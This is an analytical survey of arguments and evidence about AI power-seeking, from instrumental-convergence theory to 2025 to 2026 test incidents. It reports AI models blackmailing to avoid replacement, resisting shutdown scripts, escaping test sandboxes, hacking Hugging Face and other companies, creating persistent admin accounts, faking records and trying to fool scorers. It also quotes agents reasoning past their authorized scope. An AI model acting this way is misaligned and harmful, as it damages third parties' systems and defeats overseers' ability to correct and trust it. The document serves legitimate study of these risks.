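Both comparisons assume that AI systems will have values that compete with their desire for power. An advocate of the argument can question this assumption, because a misaligned system has faulty objectives and may lack the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank. Thorstad answers that slightly faulty objectives wouldn't be enough to make a system disempower humanity. The system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that this outweighed it. For example, suppose a system counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1 billion points and each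 paperclip as a gain of one point. If taking over would let it make a trillion more paperclips, the gain would be 1,000 times the loss.

Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems with objectives this bad. Many well-known examples of faulty goals come from simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand human instructions and morality much better. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumors and explained why that would be wrong.

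Thorstad's examples are good evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. As he notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to say so. The examples therefore don't settle whether the catastrophic goal pursuit claim is true, but they show that its advocates need a further argument.

### Three objections to the shutdown theorem

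Some researchers have looked for that argument in Turner and colleagues' theorem that most permutations of a reward function make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Thorstad raises three objections.

He first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Seeking power in the theorem's sense, which means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, wouldn't explain this either, because an agent could seek that kind of power to save the whales.

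The best reply is that people's ability to switch a system off is part of their power over it, so a system that permanently removed this ability would already have taken some control from them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if systems saw complete human disempowerment as necessary to avoid shutdown. But a system might avoid shutdown by hiding a few copies of itself, which would take far less power than taking over the world.

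His second objection is that designers could reverse the theorem's prediction by replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favor entering it.

Suppose a patient agent can either enter Dreamland or go on to one of three other final states. If Dreamland is replaced with a single shutdown state, going on is optimal in 75% of cases. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in whichever it prefers, the best of the 12 states is in Dreamland 75% of the time. With 297 Dreamland states, this rises to 99%.

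Advocates of the theorem could accept this prediction, but then developers could easily remove the danger by giving their systems a Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. If every Dreamland state is worth the same to the agent, Dreamland counts as only one state, and its share falls back to 25%. But this answer gives up the idea that we can predict behavior by counting states without knowing what the agent cares about.

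Dreamland weakens the counting method more than it weakens the worry about power. In the model, nobody can disturb an agent once it has entered Dreamland. A real system that wanted to count sheep forever would need electricity and a working computer, so it would have a reason to stop people from unplugging it. And developers who want a system to do useful work won't be satisfied with one that prefers to dream.

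Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of permutations that favor a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, if a system had learned morality reasonably well, it wouldn't be a matter of luck that it preferred its own shutdown to human disempowerment.

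Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by focusing on goals that fit an agent's training, but Thorstad argues that good training can make some of those goals far more likely than others.

Turner's later warning against treating a reward function as a system's goal applies here too. If systems don't adopt their reward as a goal, even knowing the best policies for every reward function wouldn't tell us what a particular system will try to do. The warning doesn't affect the mathematics, and training could still produce some other goal that calls for power.

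### Random desires and rational choice

Suppose an agent's desires are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices such an agent would tend to make if it were rational about the means to its ends. He finds several biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance and one toward preserving its present desires, as Bostrom had suggested. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may tend to keep their options open.

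A small example shows how the bias against chance can arise. An agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D. It values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is worth the average of two of these numbers, so it is less likely than A or B to have a very high value. The agent prefers the coin flip about 29% of the time, compared with about 35% for each of the certain outcomes.

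That bias is modest, and it can count against seeking power, because trying to overthrow human control would leave much to chance. The tendency to keep options open doesn't clearly favor a takeover either. Gallow points out that disempowering people could close off some options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. He concludes that showing that AI systems will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

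The argument is also stronger if we assume that a system can do more. Tarsney showed that almost any random agent would accept nearly absolute power if it could get it at little risk. But Gallow's conclusion still applies to a system that has to gamble for power.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions a more basic part of the argument. Bostrom's reasoning requires that power "promotes" an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal means. An action could promote a goal by making it more likely to be achieved (the probabilistic account) or, roughly, by making the world fit the goal better (the fit-based account). Sharadin argues that neither account supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

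One difficulty for the probabilistic account is deciding what to compare the action with. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of finishing a task if it works normally, a 50% chance if it stops to seize extra computers, and no chance if it does nothing. Seizing the computers makes success more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than working normally would. A defender of the thesis can avoid the word "promote" and ask which of the system's options is best overall. This is a good reply, but it makes the thesis harder to establish, because showing that power would be of some use is no longer enough.

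### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the claimed bias toward preserving desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals from change. They start from the premise that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has.

Suppose a system wants to cure a disease until noon, when it gives up that goal and starts wanting to write poetry. In the afternoon it does nothing about the disease, because it no longer has the goal of curing it. Southan and colleagues conclude that by abandoning its goal the system doesn't fail to take the means to it. The system hasn't been irrational, even though it may be worse at curing the disease.

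The obvious reply is that if, just before noon, the system wants there to be as many cures as possible *ever*, it can foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer cures. A critic in the online discussion of the paper describes such a system as trying to maximize the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times *t*, where sₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and V₀ is what the system values *now*. Because the system judges the whole future by its present values, it has a reason to protect them. The critic thinks developers will probably build systems like this, because people are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be a little like it too.

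Southan allows that an agent that believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to adopt a goal that would lead it to cause that outcome. But he says defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on this, because their thesis doesn't assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

The argument shows that rationality alone may not require an agent to preserve its goals. But it is much less reassuring about an agent whose goals concern the long-term future, because changing those goals would interfere with what it wants now. The argument also applies to only one of Bostrom's five convergent subgoals, so a system indifferent to having its goals changed could still gather resources for whatever it wanted at the time.

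### Why don't people seek more power?

People plan ahead and understand how power is useful, but most of them don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith's 2021 report quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that intelligent agents need not become ruthless conquerors and gives women as an example of a highly intelligent group that hasn't done so.

Carlsmith replies that how much power people seek depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as their goals. Most people have roughly the same abilities as their peers, live under laws that punish theft and violence, and have moral objections to many ways of gaining power. They don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the expected return is too low for the effort. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, it would be $100,000 for what might be a decade of work. But most people would take a billion dollars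 if they only had to cross the street to pick up the check.

The check example is a good argument for goal pursuit, since it shows that people who seem unambitious will take power when it is easy enough to get. It is a weaker argument for catastrophic goal pursuit, because picking up the check harms nobody. Thorstad's bank robbery is also easy, since he imagines getting away with it, but he still refuses, and disempowering humanity is more like the robbery. Carlsmith's comparison therefore works only if a misaligned system would lack scruples like Thorstad's or have much weaker ones. Carlsmith adds that human power-seeking is dangerous enough even with ethics and laws to restrain it.

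A misaligned system might also never think of seeking power, like the shrewd version of the electrical grid system. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but thinks the system's planning would have to be "pruned" so that it searches cleverly for other plans while consistently skipping the ones that gain power, even though it could recognize that they would help. He says this may turn out to be easy to achieve in training, but it strikes him as delicate.

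Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, was more optimistic. He found it plausible that developers could easily train systems that don't seek power, and he put the probability of Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment at 15%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He suggested an analogy with people, who rarely even consider plans that involve killing someone, perhaps because their upbringing taught them not to.

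Carlsmith replies that murder usually doesn't help people get what they want, since they would hate to do it and would risk prison. He expects people to consider murder more often when it serves their aims, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless society. If he is right, people avoid murderous plans partly because they have decent goals, so a system with bad goals may not avoid them.

It matters why a system doesn't consider a plan. Carlsmith compares two people. One has never thought of embezzling from their employer but would reject the idea at once. The other is a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing his elderly neighbor but hasn't noticed how easily he could do it. Neither steals, but the neighbor is safe only as long as the sociopath fails to notice the opportunity.

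Developers can deliberately train AI systems not to seek power, which evolution couldn't do when it produced people. Carlsmith expects developers to do this, and thinks it may discourage systems from thinking about power as well as from openly seeking it. But trainers can penalize only what they detect, so Garfinkel's optimism is more justified for systems that can't tell when people are watching.

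### Carlsmith's later conditions

In 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now argues that having *some* reason to seek power isn't enough, and that the typical case of misaligned power-seeking requires three sets of conditions.

The agency conditions include the planning and awareness that define an APS system. The system must also consider a plan that involves seeking power, and it must stick to its plan long enough to complete it, which an incoherent system may not do.

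The motivation conditions require the system to care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, and to care about a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but have no time to hack into them.

The incentive condition is that seeking power must be the better choice overall. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid being caught.

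Suppose she values keeping her job at 60 points, a successful theft at 100 and a failed theft at 0. She also loses some points for having to lie and steal, whether or not she succeeds.

| Chance of success | Cost of lying and stealing | Average value of trying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 45 | Keep the job |
| 99% | 5 | 94 | Steal |
| 99% | 40 | 59 | Keep the job |

Making success nearly certain changes her decision if her scruples are weak, but not if they are strong. Carlsmith thinks the same considerations will matter to AI systems, though he doesn't assume that they calculate averages so strictly.

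He expects advanced systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AI employees that can run long projects, and such systems need to plan and to care about results. He is much less sure whether systems will meet the incentive condition, even if they are superintelligent.

These conditions narrow Carlsmith's original claim considerably. In 2021 he argued that a planner with faulty objectives should be expected to seek power on *some* possible inputs. That could be true of a system that would take control only if someone handed it over, even if nobody ever did. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that systems will choose to seek power in situations they actually meet. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report. For systems that can't take over easily,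 he no longer sees a very clean argument for expecting misaligned power-seeking, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

The conditions also give developers more ways to prevent power-seeking. Carlsmith distinguishes *motivation control*, which shapes what a system wants, from *option control*, which shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. Societies use both against theft, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. Neither kind of control has to be perfect if together they make cooperation the better choice for the system.

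### Short tasks and long ambitions

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that current training methods produce the ambitious long-term goals that make power so useful. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah argues that developers were then training systems by trial and error on tasks lasting at most about a week, so we should expect models to learn to grab short-term reward instead.

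Shah finds "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but he considers such an outcome plausible enough to justify a great deal of work to prevent it.

Longer training tasks would weaken his argument because they leave more time to benefit from acquiring power. Suppose a system can spend three days acquiring extra computers and then work twice as fast. In a five-day task, it would do only four days' worth of work, so it would do better to start at once. In a seven-day task it would do eight days' worth, and in a 90-day task 174. Acquiring the computers first gets more work done only if the task lasts more than six days. If acquiring them took a month, the task would have to last more than two months.

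A system trained on long tasks could therefore learn that acquiring resources raises its reward, unless its trainers notice and penalize the behavior. But long tasks also give trainers more chances to catch unauthorized behavior and teach the system not to repeat it. The effect of longer tasks depends on which happens more often, and Shah's point about their length isn't enough to determine that.

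People already want AI systems to do long tasks. Carlsmith's examples include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. He sees little commercial reason to build systems that care about the *unlimited* future, but thinks systems could acquire such goals by accident. For example, a system that learns to avoid causing harm might interpret that as minimizing harm even in the distant future.

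Short-term goals aren't always safe. A very capable system might be able to do serious damage in a week, so the longest safe time horizon for a goal gets shorter as systems get better at gaining power quickly. Shah's argument is most convincing for systems that would need months or years to gain enough power to threaten people.

### When taking over is easy

The case for expecting catastrophic power-seeking is strongest when a system could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature assumes this by focusing on systems with a decisive strategic advantage. Such a system has little reason to fear failure. Its scruples may not protect people either, because a system that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. In the employee's case, this is like finding a second way to steal the money that loses her 5 points instead of 40.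 The remaining condition is that the system prefers the world it could create to the best one it could have without taking over.

Even then, a system wouldn't necessarily prefer to take over. It would decline if it placed enough value on people keeping control, just as Thorstad declines to rob the bank. Carlsmith also thinks a good list of prohibitions, including a direct one against taking over, might rule out most of the ways it could do so.

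Given these objections, the arguments support only a conditional claim. If a capable planner has long-term goals that give too little weight to human control, and it can gain overwhelming power at little risk, we should expect it to take that power. The arguments don't establish that most AI systems, or even most misaligned ones, will meet these conditions. They also give little reason to expect a system to attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

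Developers would have trouble testing for this tendency directly, since they can't safely give a system a real opportunity to take over. Shah accepts some risk, because a system that behaved well while weak might behave differently once it was strong enough to succeed.

It is also unclear whether any single system will ever be in that position. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible if AI abilities improve very rapidly, but not obvious, because the first superintelligent system would face many slightly weaker ones, some of which could help people guard against it. He is less hopeful that people will avoid a situation where they depend on many powerful systems and would lose control if enough of them turned against human interests. Losing control in this way would require the systems either to cooperate or to seek power separately at around the same time.

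Several AI systems are much more likely to be misaligned at the same time if they share the same flaws. Suppose a takeover would need three systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned in the relevant way. If different companies trained them by unrelated methods, so that the risks were independent, the chance that all three were misaligned would be 0.1%. If they were copies of one model and always shared its flaws, the chance would be 10%.

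## Have AI systems sought power in tests or in use?

In 2023, the case for expecting AI systems to seek power rested almost entirely on theory. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, surveyed the literature and interviewed six AI researchers, none skeptical about existential risk. She judged the conceptual arguments and formal proofs strong but the evidence from actual systems weak. Some agents had sought a form of power in toy environments, but she found no convincing real-world example.

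In an early toy case from 2019, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to grab objects in a simulated world and lock them in place so that their opponents couldn't use them. Language models had also given answers suggesting they were willing to acquire resources or protect their goals. Hadshar gave these answers little weight because the models might only have been echoing their training data and hadn't actually sought power.

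She thought power-seeking might require more capability, or more consistent pursuit of goals, than AI systems had in 2023. If so, examples should appear as developers build agents that work toward a goal for days at a time. Developers have since built such agents, and in July 2026 some of these agents broke into the computers of real companies. Researchers and developers describe the agents' behavior in different ways.

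### Three questions to ask of each case

An AI system can cause a security breach without seeking power. Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the system gain or keep access that people had not given it?
2. Did it do so as a means to a goal?
3. Did it persist when people tried to correct it?

The grid system that sends electricity only to town A does harm without gaining any access. A program that enters a restricted folder because someone mistyped a setting gains access, but not as a means to a goal. An agent that takes a password to finish a job and gives it up when an engineer objects is seeking power in a small way, but people can still correct it.

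When an agent gets around a technical barrier, such as a blocked connection, it may be treating the barrier as another puzzle to solve rather than resisting correction, especially in a test of hacking skills. An order to stop makes it much clearer what people want.

### Blackmail in fictional companies

In 2025, Anthropic placed its own models and those of other developers in fictional workplaces, gave them considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to prevent an imminent action, such as its own replacement. Anthropic also observed corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. It called this behavior *agentic misalignment*.

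Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to behave in these ways. Anthropic attributed the behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. Its summary of the results appears in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of humanlike language about AI.

If that is right, the blackmail fits all three questions well. Leverage over a person is a form of power, and the model used it to protect its goals and to stop people from acting. But all of this happened in a fictional scenario that the researchers wrote.

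The main criticism of Anthropic's blackmail test is that its story was contrived. The story gave the model a motive, an opportunity and an obstacle, so the result is good evidence that models can behave this way but poor evidence of how often they will. Suppose a model tries blackmail in half of the situations where it has a motive and the means, but only one deployment in a million creates such a situation. Ten million deployments would then produce about five attempts. When Anthropic published the results, it knew of no such case in real use.

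A model that recognizes a test may also play the role it thinks fits the scenario. Its written reasoning would look strategic whether or not it was playing a role, so a transcript cannot fully establish Anthropic's claim that models "intentionally choose" harmful actions.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The same year, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models would let a script shut them down. In the experiment, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), models worked through a series of questions, using a command to request each one. Partway through, they learned that the next request would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

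Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* grants that some systems may already resist in some situations, but adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.

Unclear instructions could explain some of the resistance. A model with questions to answer and a warning about shutdown has to work out which matters more to its user. If it guesses that the user wants the questions finished, it has misunderstood the request but isn't trying to keep power against anyone's wishes. The most informative test therefore makes both the request to shut down and the reasons for it clear. The finding that resistance may be hard to eliminate suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, at least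 for some models.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims that people might draw from such results: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too without substantial intervention, and that some future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment supports the first claim and gives some reason to believe the second. The third requires further argument, because a model getting around a script to answer a few more questions is no evidence that it would do the same if people would die as a result.

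### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account based on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

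The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had not intended the agents to reach the internet or one another.

The breach followed two months of smaller violations:

- **May.** During training, agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. One note asked other agents to upload a missing file. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet.
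- **June 26 to July 4.** Agents gained administrator control of the server, and one created a lasting account on it. Security staff noticed unusual activity on June 27 but decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **July 5 and 6.** After the server failed under the load, OpenAI discovered the break-in, blocked the route the agents had used and replaced the server.
- **July 8 to 10.** In new test runs, agents set up another message board and found another way onto the internet. One found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and shared them.
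- **July 11 to 13.** Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control of one group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the incident ran on one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The breach is therefore a real example of copies of one model sharing a flaw and acting on it together.

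The agents gained access that nobody had given them and took steps to keep it. When OpenAI cleaned up its own systems on July 20, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### What the agents wanted

The agents on the message board soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into their targets. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and reject calculated flags. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from Hugging Face's private data.

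According to METR, the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by this search for information about the scorer, rather than by a wish to steal answers. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
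| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset their practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer in about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records of other attempts in about 30, though METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI emphasizes answers more, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score. They didn't need to, because OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to fool, and the flags they had calculated would have passed.

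Many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that the user had authorized only the target server. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A few others considered alerting a human, but none tried.

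Several of the agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might help the others, which doesn't fit a simple picture of machines trying to preserve themselves. An agent that wants the group to succeed may have a reason to sacrifice itself, like the paperclip machine that steps aside for a better one.

Whether an agent took part depended largely on whether its task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

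The rule for when an attempt to gain power is worthwhile, L ÷ (G + L), helps explain this pattern. An agent that could solve its task honestly risked losing a good score if the scorer caught it cheating, but an agent with an impossible task had nothing to lose, so even a tiny chance of success was worth taking. One agent, weighing whether to end its own run for the others' benefit, wrote that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

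### Did the agents resist correction?

OpenAI made repairs in early July, but agents in the next set of runs found a new way out within days. OpenAI had wiped the old messages, but it says the research model had been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it may have learned the habit then. The repairs failed without the agents having to defend anything, because OpenAI changed the server but not the model.

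On July 13, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Some of those still running reacted mildly. One noticed that its access had stopped working, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a credential was no longer valid. But that same day, agents returned to OpenAI's own server and again obtained administrator credentials, and over the following week they broke into more of OpenAI's systems.

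These reactions are a weak test of resistance. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running early on July 12 for reasons METR could not determine. There is no sign that anyone ordered the agents to stop during the attack. OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the breach until July 20.

The agents tried to hide what they were doing, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries. The ones METR found were small experiments. In their written reasoning, the agents almost always aimed to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely to avoid detection by people. An agent that deceives a scorer already weakens one of the tools people use to notice misbehavior, but it isn't yet planning to evade the people themselves.

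METR's conclusions about motive and deception may be unreliable. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

### Three companies and 122 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs.

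These models faced a weaker barrier than OpenAI's agents did. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) explains that a configuration error had left internet access available. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, not a deliberate attempt by the models to escape. That explains how the models reached the internet, but they still broke into someone else's systems.

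The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine test. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between July 25 and 28. The agents' actions against outsiders failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

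Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted without permission in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's one in 47,000, because AISI counted failed attempts and Anthropic counted successful break-ins. The models and tasks also differed.

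AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards. It also hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online, as the legal news service Out-Law points out. A human security tester would know without being told not to attack strangers, so the missing rule is only a partial excuse, but it does make the incident weaker evidence that the agents would defy a clear prohibition. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as seeing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", of a severity it had not anticipated.

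The 2026 incidents all began in tests of hacking ability and then spread to real systems, so they are weak evidence about how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. There, developers don't ask them to hack and normally leave the safeguards on.

| Case | Gained or kept access without permission? | As a means to a goal? | Persisted against correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek (2019) | No, the game allowed it | Yes, winning | Not tested |
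| Agentic misalignment (2025) | Yes, in fiction | Yes, if their stated reasoning is accurate | Yes, in fiction |
| Shutdown resistance (2025) | Some models kept running | Perhaps, finishing the questions | Some models did, but instructions may have been unclear |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | Yes | Yes, a better test score | Got around technical barriers, barely tested against people |
| Anthropic's three incidents (disclosed July 2026) | Yes | Probably, completing the test | Unclear |
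| AISI's test (July 2026) | Tried and failed | Yes, solving the challenge | Unclear |

### Power-seeking or recklessness?

The developers' accounts favor the view that the agents were reckless. OpenAI calls the breach a byproduct of the models trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis, had a similar impression. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do (Fortune, 2026). On this view, the agents were trying to pass the test, without enough regard for whose computers they used.

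The other view is that the breach was an early, small-scale case of instrumental power-seeking. The agents collected credentials, administrator accounts and internet access because these would be useful for many later steps, and some wrote about expanding the group's general capabilities. They knew they had no permission to do this. OpenAI described the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

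These views conflict less than they seem to, because instrumental convergence is about power as a means, and power can be useful even for a goal as narrow as a test score. The Hugging Face breach therefore counts as misaligned power-seeking by Carlsmith's definition, since the agents' pursuit of a score instead of an honest solution led them to actively gain power in unintended ways. Hadshar's statement that there were no real-world examples is out of date.

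But the breach supports only what Thorstad calls goal pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue some power. No evidence suggests that the agents were seeking lasting control over anyone, or that they had a use for their access beyond the test. The breach does weaken the reassurance that Shah drew from short training tasks, because these agents broke into another company's systems even though they worked for days rather than months.

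A third possibility is that the agents had learned a habit of seeking extra access. OpenAI found that the research model increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment during one training run. In an earlier case, an agent tasked with imitating a hidden program found a way to copy the program itself and earned a reward for it. An agent with that history might seek extra access whenever it gets stuck, without working out each time what the access is for. Developers might be able to train away such a habit, but they might also create new ones when their tasks contain mistakes.

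An experiment could separate these explanations by giving agents tasks they can solve and leaving administrator access they don't need within reach. Suppose 2% of agents would take the access if they cared only about the task, and 40% would if they valued access more generally. The chance that none of 20 agents would take it is about 67% in the first case and about 0.004% in the second, so even a small experiment would be informative if the agents didn't recognize it as a test of their restraint. The rarity of solvable tasks on the message board already suggests that the agents cared only about the task.

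Testing agents under clear prohibitions would provide further evidence. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that its customers normally use, and in preliminary experiments the agents' tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This would be expected if agents overstep mainly because nobody has told them where to stop. But a careful power-seeking agent might also hold back if the new setup made it expect closer supervision.

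The most direct evidence would come from trying to correct agents mid-task. Researchers could order them to stop and give up their access, then look for hidden accounts or copied credentials. An agent whose only goal was to pass the test should have no use for these once the test was over.

METR has called for investigations that also examine whether agents would have done something worse under other conditions, and which training runs produced the behavior. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation like this to take weeks or months. METR spent six days at OpenAI and investigated neither question. It also couldn't run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and withdrawn it even from OpenAI's own researchers.

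## Could incompetent or reckless AI agents do comparable harm?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a better test score for days, with some skill. Many other AI failures look more like accidents, and some researchers expect advanced AI to fail that way too. An AI disaster would then resemble an industrial accident, in which a system in charge of something important does something senseless or careless and nobody stops it in time. The system could cause such a disaster without having a stable wrong goal or seeking power.

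The view that incompetent or reckless agents could do comparable harm assumes less about the AI system than the power-seeking argument does. In Carlsmith's later account, a power-seeking system has to plan, care about outcomes over a long enough period, and find that seeking power is its best option. An accident requires only one bad action in a high-stakes setting. As AI systems improve, people also give them longer and more important tasks, so there are more chances for a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

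The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called his version of this view the *hot mess theory*. He observed that the story of the paperclip machine assumes a "supercoherent" system, whose every action serves the same goal. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine their own plans and change their minds about what they want. He also ran a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

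The survey measured impressions, and a large company may seem less coherent than a thermostat only because it does more things. Incoherence also doesn't make a capable agent safe for weaker ones, since people have driven many other species to extinction without being especially coherent.

### Measuring the hot mess

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent AI models' errors are by giving the models the same task many times and separating the errors that stayed the same from those that changed between attempts.

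Suppose an AI system is supposed to send 50 megawatts of electricity to town B. One version always sends 40. Another sends 40 half the time and 60 the other half. Both miss by 10 every time, but the version that always sends 40 makes a consistent error, called *bias*. The other version is right on average, so its error is all *variance*. The two parts add up to the total error, and incoherence is the share that varies:

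error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Both versions of the grid system have an average squared error of 100, but the consistent version has an incoherence of 0% and the inconsistent one has an incoherence of 100%. Most real models fall in between. If a model's total error is 0.10, its incoherence is 10% when 0.01 of that comes from variation and 80% when 0.08 does.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions designed to reveal dangerous attitudes in AI systems. For most tasks, each model made at least 30 attempts per question. On the software problems, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. A model that always failed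 the same tests had high bias, and one that failed different tests each time had high variance.

Their most robust finding is that errors become more incoherent as models reason longer or take more actions. This held for every task and every leading model they measured. For example, when they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. A system with a settled goal of staying switched on should answer more consistently.

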